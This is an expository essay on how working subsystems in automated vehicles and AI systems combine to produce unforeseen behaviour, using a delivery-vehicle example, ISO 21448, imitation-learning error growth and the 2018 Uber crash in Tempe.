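Before deployment, a team can't tell one kind of unforeseen behaviour from another, since nobody has thought of any of them. But a careful review of its existing documents can find the overlooked ones, and is cheap compared with road trials. It makes sense to do this review before paying for a search for upper-bound behaviour, which rereading the documents can't uncover.

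When the results do not imply a behaviour, it matters a great deal in practice whether anyone anticipated it. *Autonomics* (2019), which proposes a new engineering discipline for autonomous systems, argues that software could detect anticipated behaviour in a simulation much as it checks the result of a test. Detecting unexpected behaviour automatically seems impossible without adequately specifying what counts as "unexpected". Human observers do better because they notice near-accidents that no one told them to look for. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) adds that established test methods need limits on what the system might do, tight enough for a sample of its behaviour to represent the whole, but do not need a list of every possible behaviour.

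### How a behaviour moves along the range

After the crash at the speed bump, the team adds the behaviour to its records. Nobody foresaw the stop before the first deployment, but for the next one the team knows that the vehicle can do this and roughly in what circumstances. It might search the vehicle's logs and find 12 such stops in 4,000 passes over a bump with someone on the pavement, a rate of 0.3%. The behaviour is now at the lower bound, because the team still can't calculate the rate for a new street with differently shaped bumps. If the team measured the tilt on each kind of bump and the tracker's error at each angle, it might be able to calculate the rate. The stops would then no longer be emergent relative to these fuller analyses.

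Deadlock followed a similar course. According to Kopetz and colleagues, it came as a surprise when computers first ran several programs at once, and nobody could explain it initially. Researchers fully explained it around 1970, and students now learn several ways to deal with it.

People can observe a behaviour without understanding it. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. Kopetz and colleagues regard this "Flash Crash" as explainable in theory, but conclusive evidence of its causes was still missing six years later. Nobody had a precise enough record of the order of events, and analysts could not see the specifications of the trading programs involved. People now know that automated markets can collapse in minutes, but they cannot predict the next collapse from the separate programs. The delivery company would have similar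 trouble explaining its vehicle's behaviour if the vehicle did not keep time-stamped records of the camera's pictures and the tracker's estimates.

A change to a learned subsystem can undo some of this progress. Suppose the detector's supplier delivers a retrained version that finds more cyclists but draws its boxes slightly too low. The tracker treats the bottom of each box as the person's feet, so it now places everyone a little too close, and the figure of 12 stops in 4,000 no longer applies. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict how such a modification will change behaviour, except in the simplest models, and says that all testing has to be repeated. The team still knows to look for stops at speed bumps, but the new detector and the old tracker may together produce other behaviour that nobody has anticipated.

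Moving to a different operating domain has much the same effect. If the company gets permission to deliver in a hilly district, the road may tilt the camera for several seconds at a time, and pedestrians may appear in positions that were rare in the training data. Adelard thinks unexpected behaviour is more likely when the training data represents the inputs poorly.

Some systems change without anyone deciding to change them. Richard and colleagues study AI agents for military command, which are language models equipped with memory and software tools. They consider an agent that retains information between sessions to be a different test article from week to week, and the set of tools and databases it uses can grow beyond the certified configuration. Their paper therefore considers when test evidence should expire, as well as how to collect it. The delivery vehicle's detector has no such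 memory, but its surroundings can change without the company's knowledge, for example if the local council builds a new kind of speed bump.

### Whether the distinction describes only the assessors

One could object that the two bounds describe the assessors rather than the vehicle. The vehicle was the same machine the day before the crash and the day after, and only the team's knowledge had changed. Rushby seems to support this objection in *Emergent Misbehavior* when he writes that the causes of such behaviour "all come down to ignorance". In his schematic example, engineers check that components A and B together guarantee one property, and that A and C together guarantee another. They overlook that something C does, perhaps when it fails, can affect how A and B interact. When all three are connected, the system violates the first property even though A and B are both working correctly.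 The same system would not have surprised the engineers if they had considered that interaction.

The objection is correct about foresight. Two companies could run identical vehicles, and the same behaviour could be at the upper bound for one and at the lower bound for the other because the second has read more accident reports. A careless team will also meet more unforeseen behaviour than a careful one. Counting unforeseen behaviours is therefore a poor way to compare the safety of two machines.

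But whether the evidence justifies putting the vehicle on the road does depend on what people know. A ship's captain is right to keep further offshore where nobody has surveyed the seabed, even though uncharted rocks are no different from charted ones. Similarly, the company that has never heard of vehicles stopping at speed bumps needs to do more work before deployment, or allow a larger safety margin, than a company that has, even though their vehicles are the same.

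The system itself also affects how much its assessors can find out. Rushby points out that some complex systems have no accurate description simpler than the system itself, while all analysis relies on simplified descriptions. Kopetz and colleagues discuss "hidden channels", flows of information through the environment that designers failed to include in their models. In the delivery vehicle, information about the shape of the road reached the tracker through the wheels and the angle of the camera, a route that no interface document would show. A system with many hidden channels will probably surprise a competent team more often than one with few.

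Two assessors with the same documents should agree on what those documents imply, so whether a behaviour could be calculated from them depends less on who is asking. Whether it was foreseen depends on what a particular group of people had written down by a particular date. An assessor who calls a behaviour "upper-bound" should therefore say whose records show that nobody foresaw it, and the date of those records.

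### Fromm's types

The computer scientist Jochen Fromm produced a well-known classification that also grades emergence by predictability. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call it standard and apply it to groups of AI agents. Fromm, in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, sorts cases mainly by feedback, and in particular by whether the state of the whole affects what its parts do next:

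| Type | Feedback | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| I, simple | None from the whole to its parts | Predictable |
| II, weak | Simple, either positive or negative | In principle, though not in every detail |
| III, multiple | Many kinds, often with learning or adaptation | Chaotic or not predictable at all |
| IV, strong | All of the above, including feedback between different systems | Not predictable even in principle |

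The two schemes agree at the lowest level. Type I includes the intended functions of ordinary machines such as clocks, which engineers can predict from the parts. In the terms used here, such functions are not emergent. Fromm's description of Type II also fits much lower-bound behaviour, in which people know the general pattern but not the details. Type IV is strong emergence, which doesn't seem necessary to explain how a braking vehicle behaves.

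Beyond that they differ, because a type depends on how a system works and doesn't change as we learn more about the system. The stop at the speed bump came from a one-way chain that ran from the bump through the camera, detector, tracker and planner to the brake. It therefore seems to be Type I, which Fromm's table lists as predictable, yet nobody predicted it. The creeping vehicle's braking changes what its planner does next, and this feedback suggests Type II, although two lines of arithmetic would have been enough to foresee the behaviour.

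Complicated feedback doesn't put a behaviour at the upper bound either. Altmann and colleagues give cooperation in social games such as the prisoner's dilemma, which researchers have known about for decades, as an example of Type III. Darius and colleagues use imagined scenarios to identify risks before they occur. In one, AI agents trading electricity in a smart grid might all rush to buy or sell together, or might keep prices high without any explicit agreement. Both behaviours probably involve enough feedback for Type III. Because the scenario describes them, the builders of such a grid can foresee them, even if nobody can yet calculate how likely they are.

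Fromm's types may still help engineers decide where to look, because a system with many feedback loops has more places where unforeseen behaviour can arise than a simple chain does. But "Type I" does not guarantee predictability, and an assessor who assumed it did would have missed the speed bump.

### Expected and unexpected effects

Kopetz and colleagues classify emergent behaviour by whether designers expect it and whether it is beneficial or detrimental. Expected and beneficial behaviour is the normal result of deliberate design, while unexpected benefits are a pleasant surprise. They say designers can avoid expected harm by following proper design rules, so the problem case is unexpected harm. As knowledge grows, they say, engineers should aim to move harmful behaviours from the unexpected group into the expected one. They give deadlock as an example.

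The scheme by Kopetz and colleagues is the closest published match to the two bounds. Its unexpected behaviour corresponds roughly to the upper bound, and the stops at speed bumps first moved from unexpected to expected. The main difference is that the scheme classifies behaviour by whether it is expected and whether it is harmful, while the two bounds consider whether it is expected and whether it can be calculated. The scheme therefore has no separate category for harmful behaviour that engineers expect but can't calculate, such as missed stops.

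Kopetz and colleagues claim that design rules can avoid expected harm. This is plausible for deadlock, which programmers can prevent by making every program reserve its resources in the same order. It is much less plausible for learned subsystems. The delivery vehicle's team expects its detector to miss some people several times in a row but has no rule to prevent this. Kopetz and colleagues are also cautious about how far knowledge will grow. Most of the combined systems they have in mind include older or bought-in parts that the builders know very little about.

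Like Stepney and colleagues, they define emergence by the need for new concepts, which does not depend on what any observer knows. But their practical advice depends on whether a behaviour is expected, so it relies on what people know, as the two bounds do.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Road-vehicle engineers already formally divide dangers into known and unknown. ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise when nothing has broken. Its subject is "the safety of the intended functionality", defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies (ISO, 2022). An insufficiency is either an inadequate specification or a part that does not perform well enough. Burton and McDermid explain that a "triggering condition" is a circumstance that reveals such an insufficiency, such as difficult lighting that affects a camera.

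The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), which applies the standard to software that plans a car's path, describes the goal as reducing the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. A team can count only the known ones, so it has to argue about how likely the unknown ones are.

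The standard requires engineers to evaluate each known hazardous scenario and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can change the design or restrict the conditions in which the vehicle operates. For example, the delivery company could make the tracker correct for tilt or keep the vehicle off streets with speed bumps.

Engineers cannot individually evaluate unknown hazardous scenarios, which ISO labels "Area 3" in a draft of the standard. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), they must instead set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and use verification and validation results to show that the risk from unknown scenarios meets them. They must also plan how to monitor the vehicle in service, including checking whether their risk estimate at release was accurate. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the standards body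 ASAM, summarises the aim as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting further, unsafe ones.

Under both ISO 21448 and the two bounds, known and unknown dangers need different evidence, and engineers should keep turning unknown dangers into known ones. But the standard classifies scenarios, whereas the two bounds classify behaviours. This difference matters in the speed bump example, because the team might well have catalogued "speed bump, person on pavement" as harmless without foreseeing the emergency stop.

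The standard also covers dangers that are not emergent. For example, low sun can blind a camera, but this is a weakness of one subsystem, and its makers can find it on a test bench. The division into known and unknown also doesn't show whether engineers can calculate the danger. The man who steps out from behind a van and the person whom the detector repeatedly misses both belong to known hazardous scenarios. The team can calculate the speed of the first collision to within a few kilometres an hour, but has no idea how often the second will happen.

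Burton and McDermid find the standard weakest on unknown triggering conditions. It gives no guidance on how to set a numerical criterion for deciding that few enough remain. They think some will inevitably remain in complex systems, and that the hardest to predict are those that combine particular states of the environment with particular states of the vehicle. They conclude that engineers also need to build vehicles that can cope with unforeseen events, a need they say the standard does not address.

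## How subsystems that pass their own tests produce new behaviour together

No part of the delivery vehicle was broken when it stopped for a bystander at the speed bump. Engineers have described several ways in which working subsystems can combine to do something that none of their own tests showed, and five of them come up repeatedly:

| Mechanism | Input | Process | Outcome | Usual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
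| Correlated errors | Misses that come in runs | A rule that depends on runs meets far more of them than the average error suggests | The system loses a person for a second or more | Lower |
| Thresholds, timers and resets | A slightly late or slightly wrong output | The output falls on the wrong side of a fixed limit in conventional code | A large change in what the system does | Upper, until someone observes it |
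| Closed loops | A small mistake | The resulting action changes the next inputs | Mistakes accumulate | Lower |
| Updates | A more accurate model | Other subsystems still compensate for the old errors | The whole system gets worse | Lower for the general risk, upper for the particular effect |
| Composition failures | Sound evidence about some of the subsystems together | Another subsystem interferes, or a requirement is missing | The system breaks a rule that engineers had checked, or one that nobody wrote down | Upper |

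The usual way of organising the work makes all five easy to miss. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* points out that developers typically build and evaluate the parts of such a system in isolation, even though the parts share limited computing time and can pass errors to each other once connected. For example, developers commonly judge a predictive model by its accuracy on stored data rather than by how much it improves the decisions that depend on it.

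### Errors that come in runs

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of pictures. At ten pictures a second, how likely is it to miss her for a whole second? Let *p* be the average miss rate and *r* the probability that one miss follows another. The chance that a given stretch of *k* pictures contains nothing but misses is then:

> p × rᵏ⁻¹

Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of pictures on average. If the first detector's misses are independent, its chance of missing ten in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the second has a 90% chance of missing a picture after missing the previous one, its chance of missing ten in a row is 0.05 × 0.9⁹, or about 1.9%, which is roughly 200 billion times as high. The second detector still averages 5% because it has long runs of successful detections as well as long runs of misses. After a successful detection, it misses the next picture only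 about 0.5% of the time.

A high *r* is quite plausible for a learned detector. Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that such a detector will err consistently on very similar inputs, and two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are usually very similar. Tracker designers still tend to assume that errors are independent over time.

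Motro and Ghosh show the effect of assuming that misses are independent, using a car from a public driving dataset. The detector missed the car for three time steps, probably because it was far away and its black paint absorbed the laser light. Suppose the tracker had put the probability that the car was there at 99.9%. If each miss has an independent 5% chance of happening when a car is present, three misses reduce that probability to 11%, even though the car is still on the road. If the calculation allows for misses that persist, the probability falls only to 87.5%. The tracker could therefore produce the 11% figure even if its designers had given it exactly the right average miss rate.

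Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, studied a real detector that finds cars in laser scans taken ten times a second. In their case, a vehicle approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h and should brake. Its tracker forgets a car only after nine missed scans in a row. Using physics and simulation, they found that a 0.48-second interruption in braking causes a crash if it comes at the worst moment. An interruption that long takes five more missed scans, so the detector has to miss the car at least 14 times, in an approach of at most 55 scans, to cause a crash.

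In ordinary test scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 scans. Salay and colleagues used a confidence limit of 6.7% and treated the misses as independent, which gave a chance of at most about 1 in 87,000 per approach. But they concede that this assumption is not valid for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. With a 5% miss rate and the value of 0.9 used above, the detector would miss all of the first 14 scans in 1.3% of approaches, more than a thousand times their figure.

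When a car's perception software intermittently fails to detect another vehicle, the length of the gaps in detection can matter more than the number of misses. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues tested this in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a simulator and Apollo, an open-source driving system. They replaced Apollo's perception software with a generator of artificial errors to vary how often the car detected the vehicle ahead and how long each gap lasted. Raising the detection rate helped prevent collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. Gap length had a much stronger effect, and a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

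Some researchers now test how trackers handle gaps in detection. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) groups these gaps by length and counts a tracker as successful only if it gives a pedestrian the same identity throughout the gap.

This mechanism usually produces lower-bound behaviour, like the delivery vehicle's missed stops.

### Thresholds, timers and resets

Conventional code often turns a gradual quantity into a yes or a no, for good reasons. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) describes a collision-warning system that at first gave too many false warnings. Its developers made it wait for a minimum number of consecutive frames before switching a warning on or off. Results improved in every experiment, but only slightly on real camera data without human annotations, where errors in estimated distance made the tracker split one object into two or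 swap two objects. Such a rule evidently works better against brief, random errors than against more structured ones.

Rules that count errors also magnify small changes in the error rate. In the stopped-car case, Salay and colleagues had only 67 test scans of crowded scenes, so their confidence limit for the miss rate there was 11%, compared with 6.7% elsewhere. This limit was less than twice as high, but the calculated chance of 14 misses was about 180 times as high. Crowded scenes made up 3.5% of the test data but contributed nearly 90% of the calculated risk.

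The delivery vehicle's tracker resets its count whenever the detector misses an object in a picture before the third detection. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at full speed when a child runs out 17 metres ahead. If the detector finds the child in three pictures in a row, the vehicle covers up to 3 metres before it brakes, then needs 12 more, and stops 2 metres short of the child. If the detector misses the child in the third picture, the count goes back to zero, and the next three detections in a row start when the child is 14 metres away. That leaves 11 metres for braking, so the vehicle hits the child at 36 × √(1 − 11/12), or about 10 km/h. A miss one picture later would make no difference, because the planner would already have ordered the stop.

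Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *ADPerf*, found a longer chain of this kind in Autoware, another open-source driving system. In their simulation, a car took 30 seconds to travel 60 metres and change lanes. When they added four vehicles to the neighbouring lane, the car stopped and never moved again, even when it was safe to change lanes.

The detector was as accurate as before but slower, because there were more vehicles to find. The share of laser scans that took more than 100 milliseconds to process rose from 13.8% to 23%, and a real-time system drops scans that arrive so late. When an object went undetected for more than one second, the tracker treated it as gone, then treated its next detection as a new object with no history. The car predicted the object's path badly without that history, and the mismatch between the prediction and the next detection made the car replan its route.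 Frequent replanning takes a lot of computing, and the car froze.

Autoware's tracker keeps an object's history through a gap of 0.9 seconds but loses it after a gap of 1.1 seconds, even though the two gaps have almost the same effect on a detector's average accuracy. Tests of the individual parts could easily have been reassuring. When Pham and colleagues tested a different path predictor from Autoware's on its own, dropped scans changed its predicted end positions by at most 0.34 metres on average, and they called it resilient. However, they never removed more than two scans in a row, so their test could not have shown what happens when a one-second timer runs out.

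Piazzoni and colleagues found that the same weakness can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. In one experiment, their simulated car detected a pedestrian perfectly in every frame, but the tracker sometimes lost the connection between frames and treated the pedestrian as new, which left the car with no estimate of the pedestrian's speed. As the chance of losing the track approached one half, the car no longer braked for a pedestrian crossing the road. Frequent short losses had caused much less trouble when the car was following another vehicle, which was already in its path. The car has to predict where someone is going if they are only about to enter its path.

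Most individual perception errors have little effect on driving. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) estimated the unnecessary slowing, hard braking or swerving that each perception error in two public datasets would cause. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they chose. They recommend these measures for finding the errors worth studying, but say the measures cannot replace closed-loop testing.

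Engineers know in general that fixed limits have this effect, but a particular chain, such as the one from four extra vehicles to a frozen car, is hard to foresee. It therefore usually starts at the upper bound and moves towards the lower bound once a test exposes it.

### Closed loops

When engineers test a subsystem on recorded data, its output does not affect the next input. On the road, a vehicle's braking and steering change what its camera films next.

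The early version of the delivery vehicle's planner could form such a loop with the camera, because it cancelled an order to stop as soon as the danger seemed to have passed. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres a second and starts to brake for a man 20 metres ahead. Its nose dips by two degrees, so the man's feet appear higher in the picture and the tracker places him almost 38 metres away. At that distance the vehicle would take nearly four seconds to reach him, so the planner cancels the stop. The nose comes up, the tracker places him 20 metres away again, and the planner orders another stop. Neither tests with a fixed camera nor a brake test with no camera would show this.

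The best-studied loops involve imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Suppose the delivery company trains a steering model on recordings of human drivers. The drivers rarely stray from the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few pictures taken from the edge. If the model makes a small mistake and drifts towards the kerb, it receives pictures unlike those in its training data, so its next decision is more likely to be wrong.

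Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it remains in situations like the expert's, and suppose that, in the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake. In a task of *T* steps, a mistake at the first step spoils all *T* of them, a mistake at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most:

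> ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

If the model makes one mistake in a thousand decisions, this comes to about 0.06 bad steps in a task of 10 steps and about 5 in a task of 100. Making the task ten times longer produces about 90 times as many bad steps. A model that recovered immediately from each mistake would average only 0.1 bad steps in 100. Tests on the drivers' recordings can give the same error rate for both models, because the recordings don't show what either would do after leaving the middle of the lane. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) likewise attributes the squared growth to an inability to get back on track, and notes that the loss cannot exceed the total number of steps.

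Later work found conditions under which the loss grows more slowly. In an algorithm called DAgger, the learner acts and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) explains that the loss then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, provided that the loss from recovering after one bad action does not grow with the length of the task. If recovery is impossible, the guarantee is no better than before. The 2020 paper on fundamental limits had also shown that, in the worst case, asking the expert gives no advantage over plain copying.

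For plain copying, Ross and Bagnell's rule for converting an error rate into a loss cannot be improved. But *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that in the example that proves this, a learner needs only one demonstration to copy the expert perfectly. The rule therefore describes what follows from a given error rate, and doesn't show that longer tasks always need far more data.

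Foster and colleagues took this further by changing how the learner scores its attempts, from counting mistakes to a "logarithmic loss", which penalises the learner more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. They proved that the shortfall in reward from plain copying can then grow only in proportion to the number of steps, if the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation and the learner uses the same learned numbers throughout the task. If the total reward is also fixed, the shortfall need not grow with task length at all. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copy worse.

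These proofs mostly assume that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. That assumption may well fail for the steering model, since a human driver can hear a motorcycle before it comes into the camera's view. Foster and colleagues think that instability in copied behaviour probably occurs in practice and that existing theory is too coarse to explain it. An assessor who has only an error rate measured on recordings can't use their result, and Ross and Bagnell's pessimistic bound still applies.

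Behaviour from closed loops usually lies at the lower bound. Researchers have known about this kind of error growth since at least 2010, but how bad it gets depends on how well each system recovers, which tests on recordings do not measure. A loop that runs through something nobody thought of as a connection, such as the vehicle's suspension, can easily start at the upper bound.

### Updates that make the whole system worse

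Replacing a subsystem with one that does better on every measure in its own tests can make the whole system worse. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes one way this happens. A team that needs a slightly different version of an existing model may train a second model to correct the first one's output, and other teams may then add further corrections on top. Eventually, improving any one of the models can harm the system, because the corrections suit only the old errors. Sculley and colleagues also warned about "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners.

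Hand-written rules can also be tuned to old errors. The delivery vehicle's team chose to require three detections in a row because the detector's false alarms were brief. Suppose that the old detector drew a false box in 1% of pictures, independently each time. At 36,000 pictures an hour, it would produce three in a row about once every 28 hours. The supplier then delivers a detector that draws half as many false boxes, in only 0.5% of pictures, but half of them are followed by another in the same place. The new detector produces runs of three or more over 20 times an hour, so the vehicle brakes for nothing far more often than before.

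This example also shows a risk in reusing an old safety argument. Salay and colleagues designed theirs so that a new detector directly affects only the error rates at the bottom, from which engineers can automatically recalculate the claims above. Recalculating this way saves a lot of work, and it is sound if the new detector's errors are spread over time in the same way as the old one's. Otherwise, the formula that connects the error rates to the crash rate also has to change. Salay and colleagues also mention that a driving policy might avoid busy roads because the current detector performs badly on them, which is another dependence that an update could disturb.

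A run-time monitor can also become outdated when the neural network it checks is retrained. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, say that designers must allow for this, and criticise monitors that look for abnormal activity inside the network for failing to do so. Retraining changes the network's internal numbers, so activity that signalled trouble in the old version may be normal in the new one. Salvi and colleagues' monitor instead learns which conditions, such as weather and image contrast, go with unreliable detections. It can continue learning when a new version arrives, but someone must still give it examples of that version's mistakes.

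The same problem affects programs that pass a language model's output to conventional code. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave programming problems to two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, and asked for code only. The share of answers that worked unedited fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the newer version did better than the older one. A program that ran the newer version's answers directly would have failed most of the time, even though a person reading them would hardly have noticed the marks.

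Most teams know that an update can cause trouble somewhere, but it is harder to foresee which subsystem it will disrupt, especially if that subsystem belongs to an undeclared consumer.

### Composition failures

Rushby considers a system in which engineers have verified every part and every property they thought of, and asks how it can still fail. One answer is his example of three components, in which C disturbs the interaction of A and B. If P and Q are the properties that the engineers checked, ∥ means "running together with", ⊢ means "guarantees" and ⊬ means "does not guarantee", the situation is:

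> A ∥ B ⊢ P and A ∥ C ⊢ Q, but A ∥ B ∥ C ⊬ P

The proof of P no longer holds once a third subsystem is added, because it relied on the unwritten assumption that nothing else would affect A and B. Rushby calls these failures "unanticipated interactions" and "overlooked assumptions", and says they are why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

In the delivery vehicle, A could be the onboard computer, B the tracker and C the detector. Tested on the computer without the detector, the tracker updates every track within a tenth of a second (property P) and needs 20 milliseconds of computing time per picture. Tested on the computer without the tracker, the detector processes ten pictures a second (property Q) and usually needs 60 milliseconds for each. Outside a school at the end of the day, though, the detector needs 95 milliseconds. It still finishes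 each picture in time, but P fails because only 5 milliseconds remain for the tracker.

This failure was merely overlooked if the detector's team had recorded the 95 milliseconds, but emergent if the team had recorded only the usual 60. Rushby's category covers both cases.

Subsystems can also interfere with each other through routes that no designer intended. Rushby mentions one program writing into another's memory and one program monopolising the processor. Engineers can prevent both by strictly separating the resources each program may use. Rushby warns that this still leaves routes through the physical machine, such as the one between Concorde's tyres and its fuel tanks.

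Rushby's other answer is that the system may violate a requirement that nobody thought to state. For example, the delivery vehicle might stop for two people talking in the road and block the exit of a fire station while it waits. It would still meet every requirement in its assurance case, because none of them covers blocking emergency exits. Anyone who had tried to verify that the vehicle never blocks an emergency exit would have found the problem at once.

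Such requirements are easy to omit because they often use concepts that don't apply to any single part. Black and Koopman suggest giving each component a local goal so that together the goals amount to the system's safety goal. They accept that some unknown extra condition, X, may also be needed, and they want engineers to make X as small as possible. Rushby objects that this oversimplifies how local goals combine when components interact.

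A learned subsystem can make an unstated requirement more dangerous, since training may find a solution that a person would have ruled out. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, imagine a drone that learns to avoid collisions by earning rewards. It learns to bank left to avoid other aircraft, which often works. But when two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right. If the drone banks left while a human pilot obeys the rule, both aircraft move to the same side, even though the drone has made no error by the standard of its training objective.

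Composition failures start at the upper bound almost by definition, since Rushby's two categories are interactions and requirements that nobody anticipated. Engineers can often fix such a failure completely once they discover it, for example by reserving computing time for the tracker or adding the missing requirement. Errors that come in runs are much harder to fix completely.

### How these mechanisms differ from unfamiliar inputs

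A learned subsystem can also fail on its own when it receives an input unlike its training data. Such a failure may be just as dangerous, but it isn't emergent if testing that subsystem alone with that input would reveal it. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a collision of this kind. A simulated car running Apollo turned left and hit a deer that its perception software never detected. When the researchers replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, there was no collision. Testing the perception software alone with deer in its input would have revealed the weakness.

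The same researchers observed a collision with a pedestrian that is harder to classify. The car detected the pedestrian when it first planned its path, then lost them for a few frames and planned a new path as though the road were clear. Over the four seconds before the crash, it detected the pedestrian only 45% of the time. Detection became reliable only about half a second before impact, which was too late. A test of the detector alone would reveal the low detection rate, but not that a few missed frames were enough for the planner to discard a path that had taken the pedestrian into account. The researchers found that such outcomes often came from a chain of failures with no single source.

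The frozen car and the pedestrian whom Piazzoni and colleagues' car detected in every frame are clearer cases, because the detections were as good as before in the first and perfect in the second. More training pictures might have saved the deer but would not have helped in either of these cases.

Closed loops make the distinction less clear. The steering model does fail on unfamiliar pictures near the kerb, but the vehicle got there through its own earlier steering, so a test on the drivers' recordings would not include those pictures. Smith and colleagues also make it less clear by defining "unexpected performance" to include system-level emergent effects. They suggest two main reasons for unexpected performance: a shift between the training data and the conditions of use, and insufficient validation. The first reason does not fit the school example, where the detector could have been trained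 on thousands of crowded streets and still left the tracker too little time.

Engineers can tell the two kinds of failure apart by replaying the recorded inputs to each subsystem separately and checking its outputs against its own requirements. If one subsystem violates them, as Apollo's perception software did with the deer, the team should start there. If every subsystem passes, the cause probably lies in how they are connected or in the requirements. The replay has to preserve the original timing, because a detector that receives each scan only when it is ready will never drop any.

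## Recorded cases in automated vehicles and software agents

Investigators can make this kind of comparison after a real accident if the vehicle kept good records. The three vehicle cases here showed little sign that any part had broken. But much of what happened followed from rules the companies had written themselves, so an engineer might have predicted it without running the whole system. Only the Cruise collision comes close to the upper bound.

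### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The driving system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 71 km/h:

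| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
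| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

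Whenever an object's classification changed, the path-prediction software stopped using the positions it had previously recorded for that object. It then assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would probably travel along the lane. Neither assumption fitted someone walking across the road. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if the system kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

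Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to check the danger and look for another path, and the operator time to take over. If the danger remained, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the lost positions did more harm than the delay. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, increasing by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 46 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, but only about 22 metres away when the delay began. Braking as soon as the delay began would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to perhaps 50 or 55. A full record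 of the woman's positions might not have produced the right prediction in time, but a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the crash could have prevented it.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. The engineers prevented a harmful interaction they had foreseen, but also removed a layer of protection. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have performed worse.

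The published evidence doesn't settle how much of this was emergent. The classifier failed on its own, and tests on recordings of people pushing bicycles at night could have revealed that. The other subsystems seem to have followed their designs. Anyone who compared those designs could have worked out that an object whose classification kept changing would not get a useful predicted path. If Uber's engineers also knew how often classifications changed, they had merely overlooked the failure, but if they didn't know, it was emergent relative to their analyses. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, but that experience had not prompted them to fix the problem.

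After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. The company also allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision and restored Volvo's emergency braking. Now that this failure is known, engineers can test for it by changing an object's classification in a simulation.

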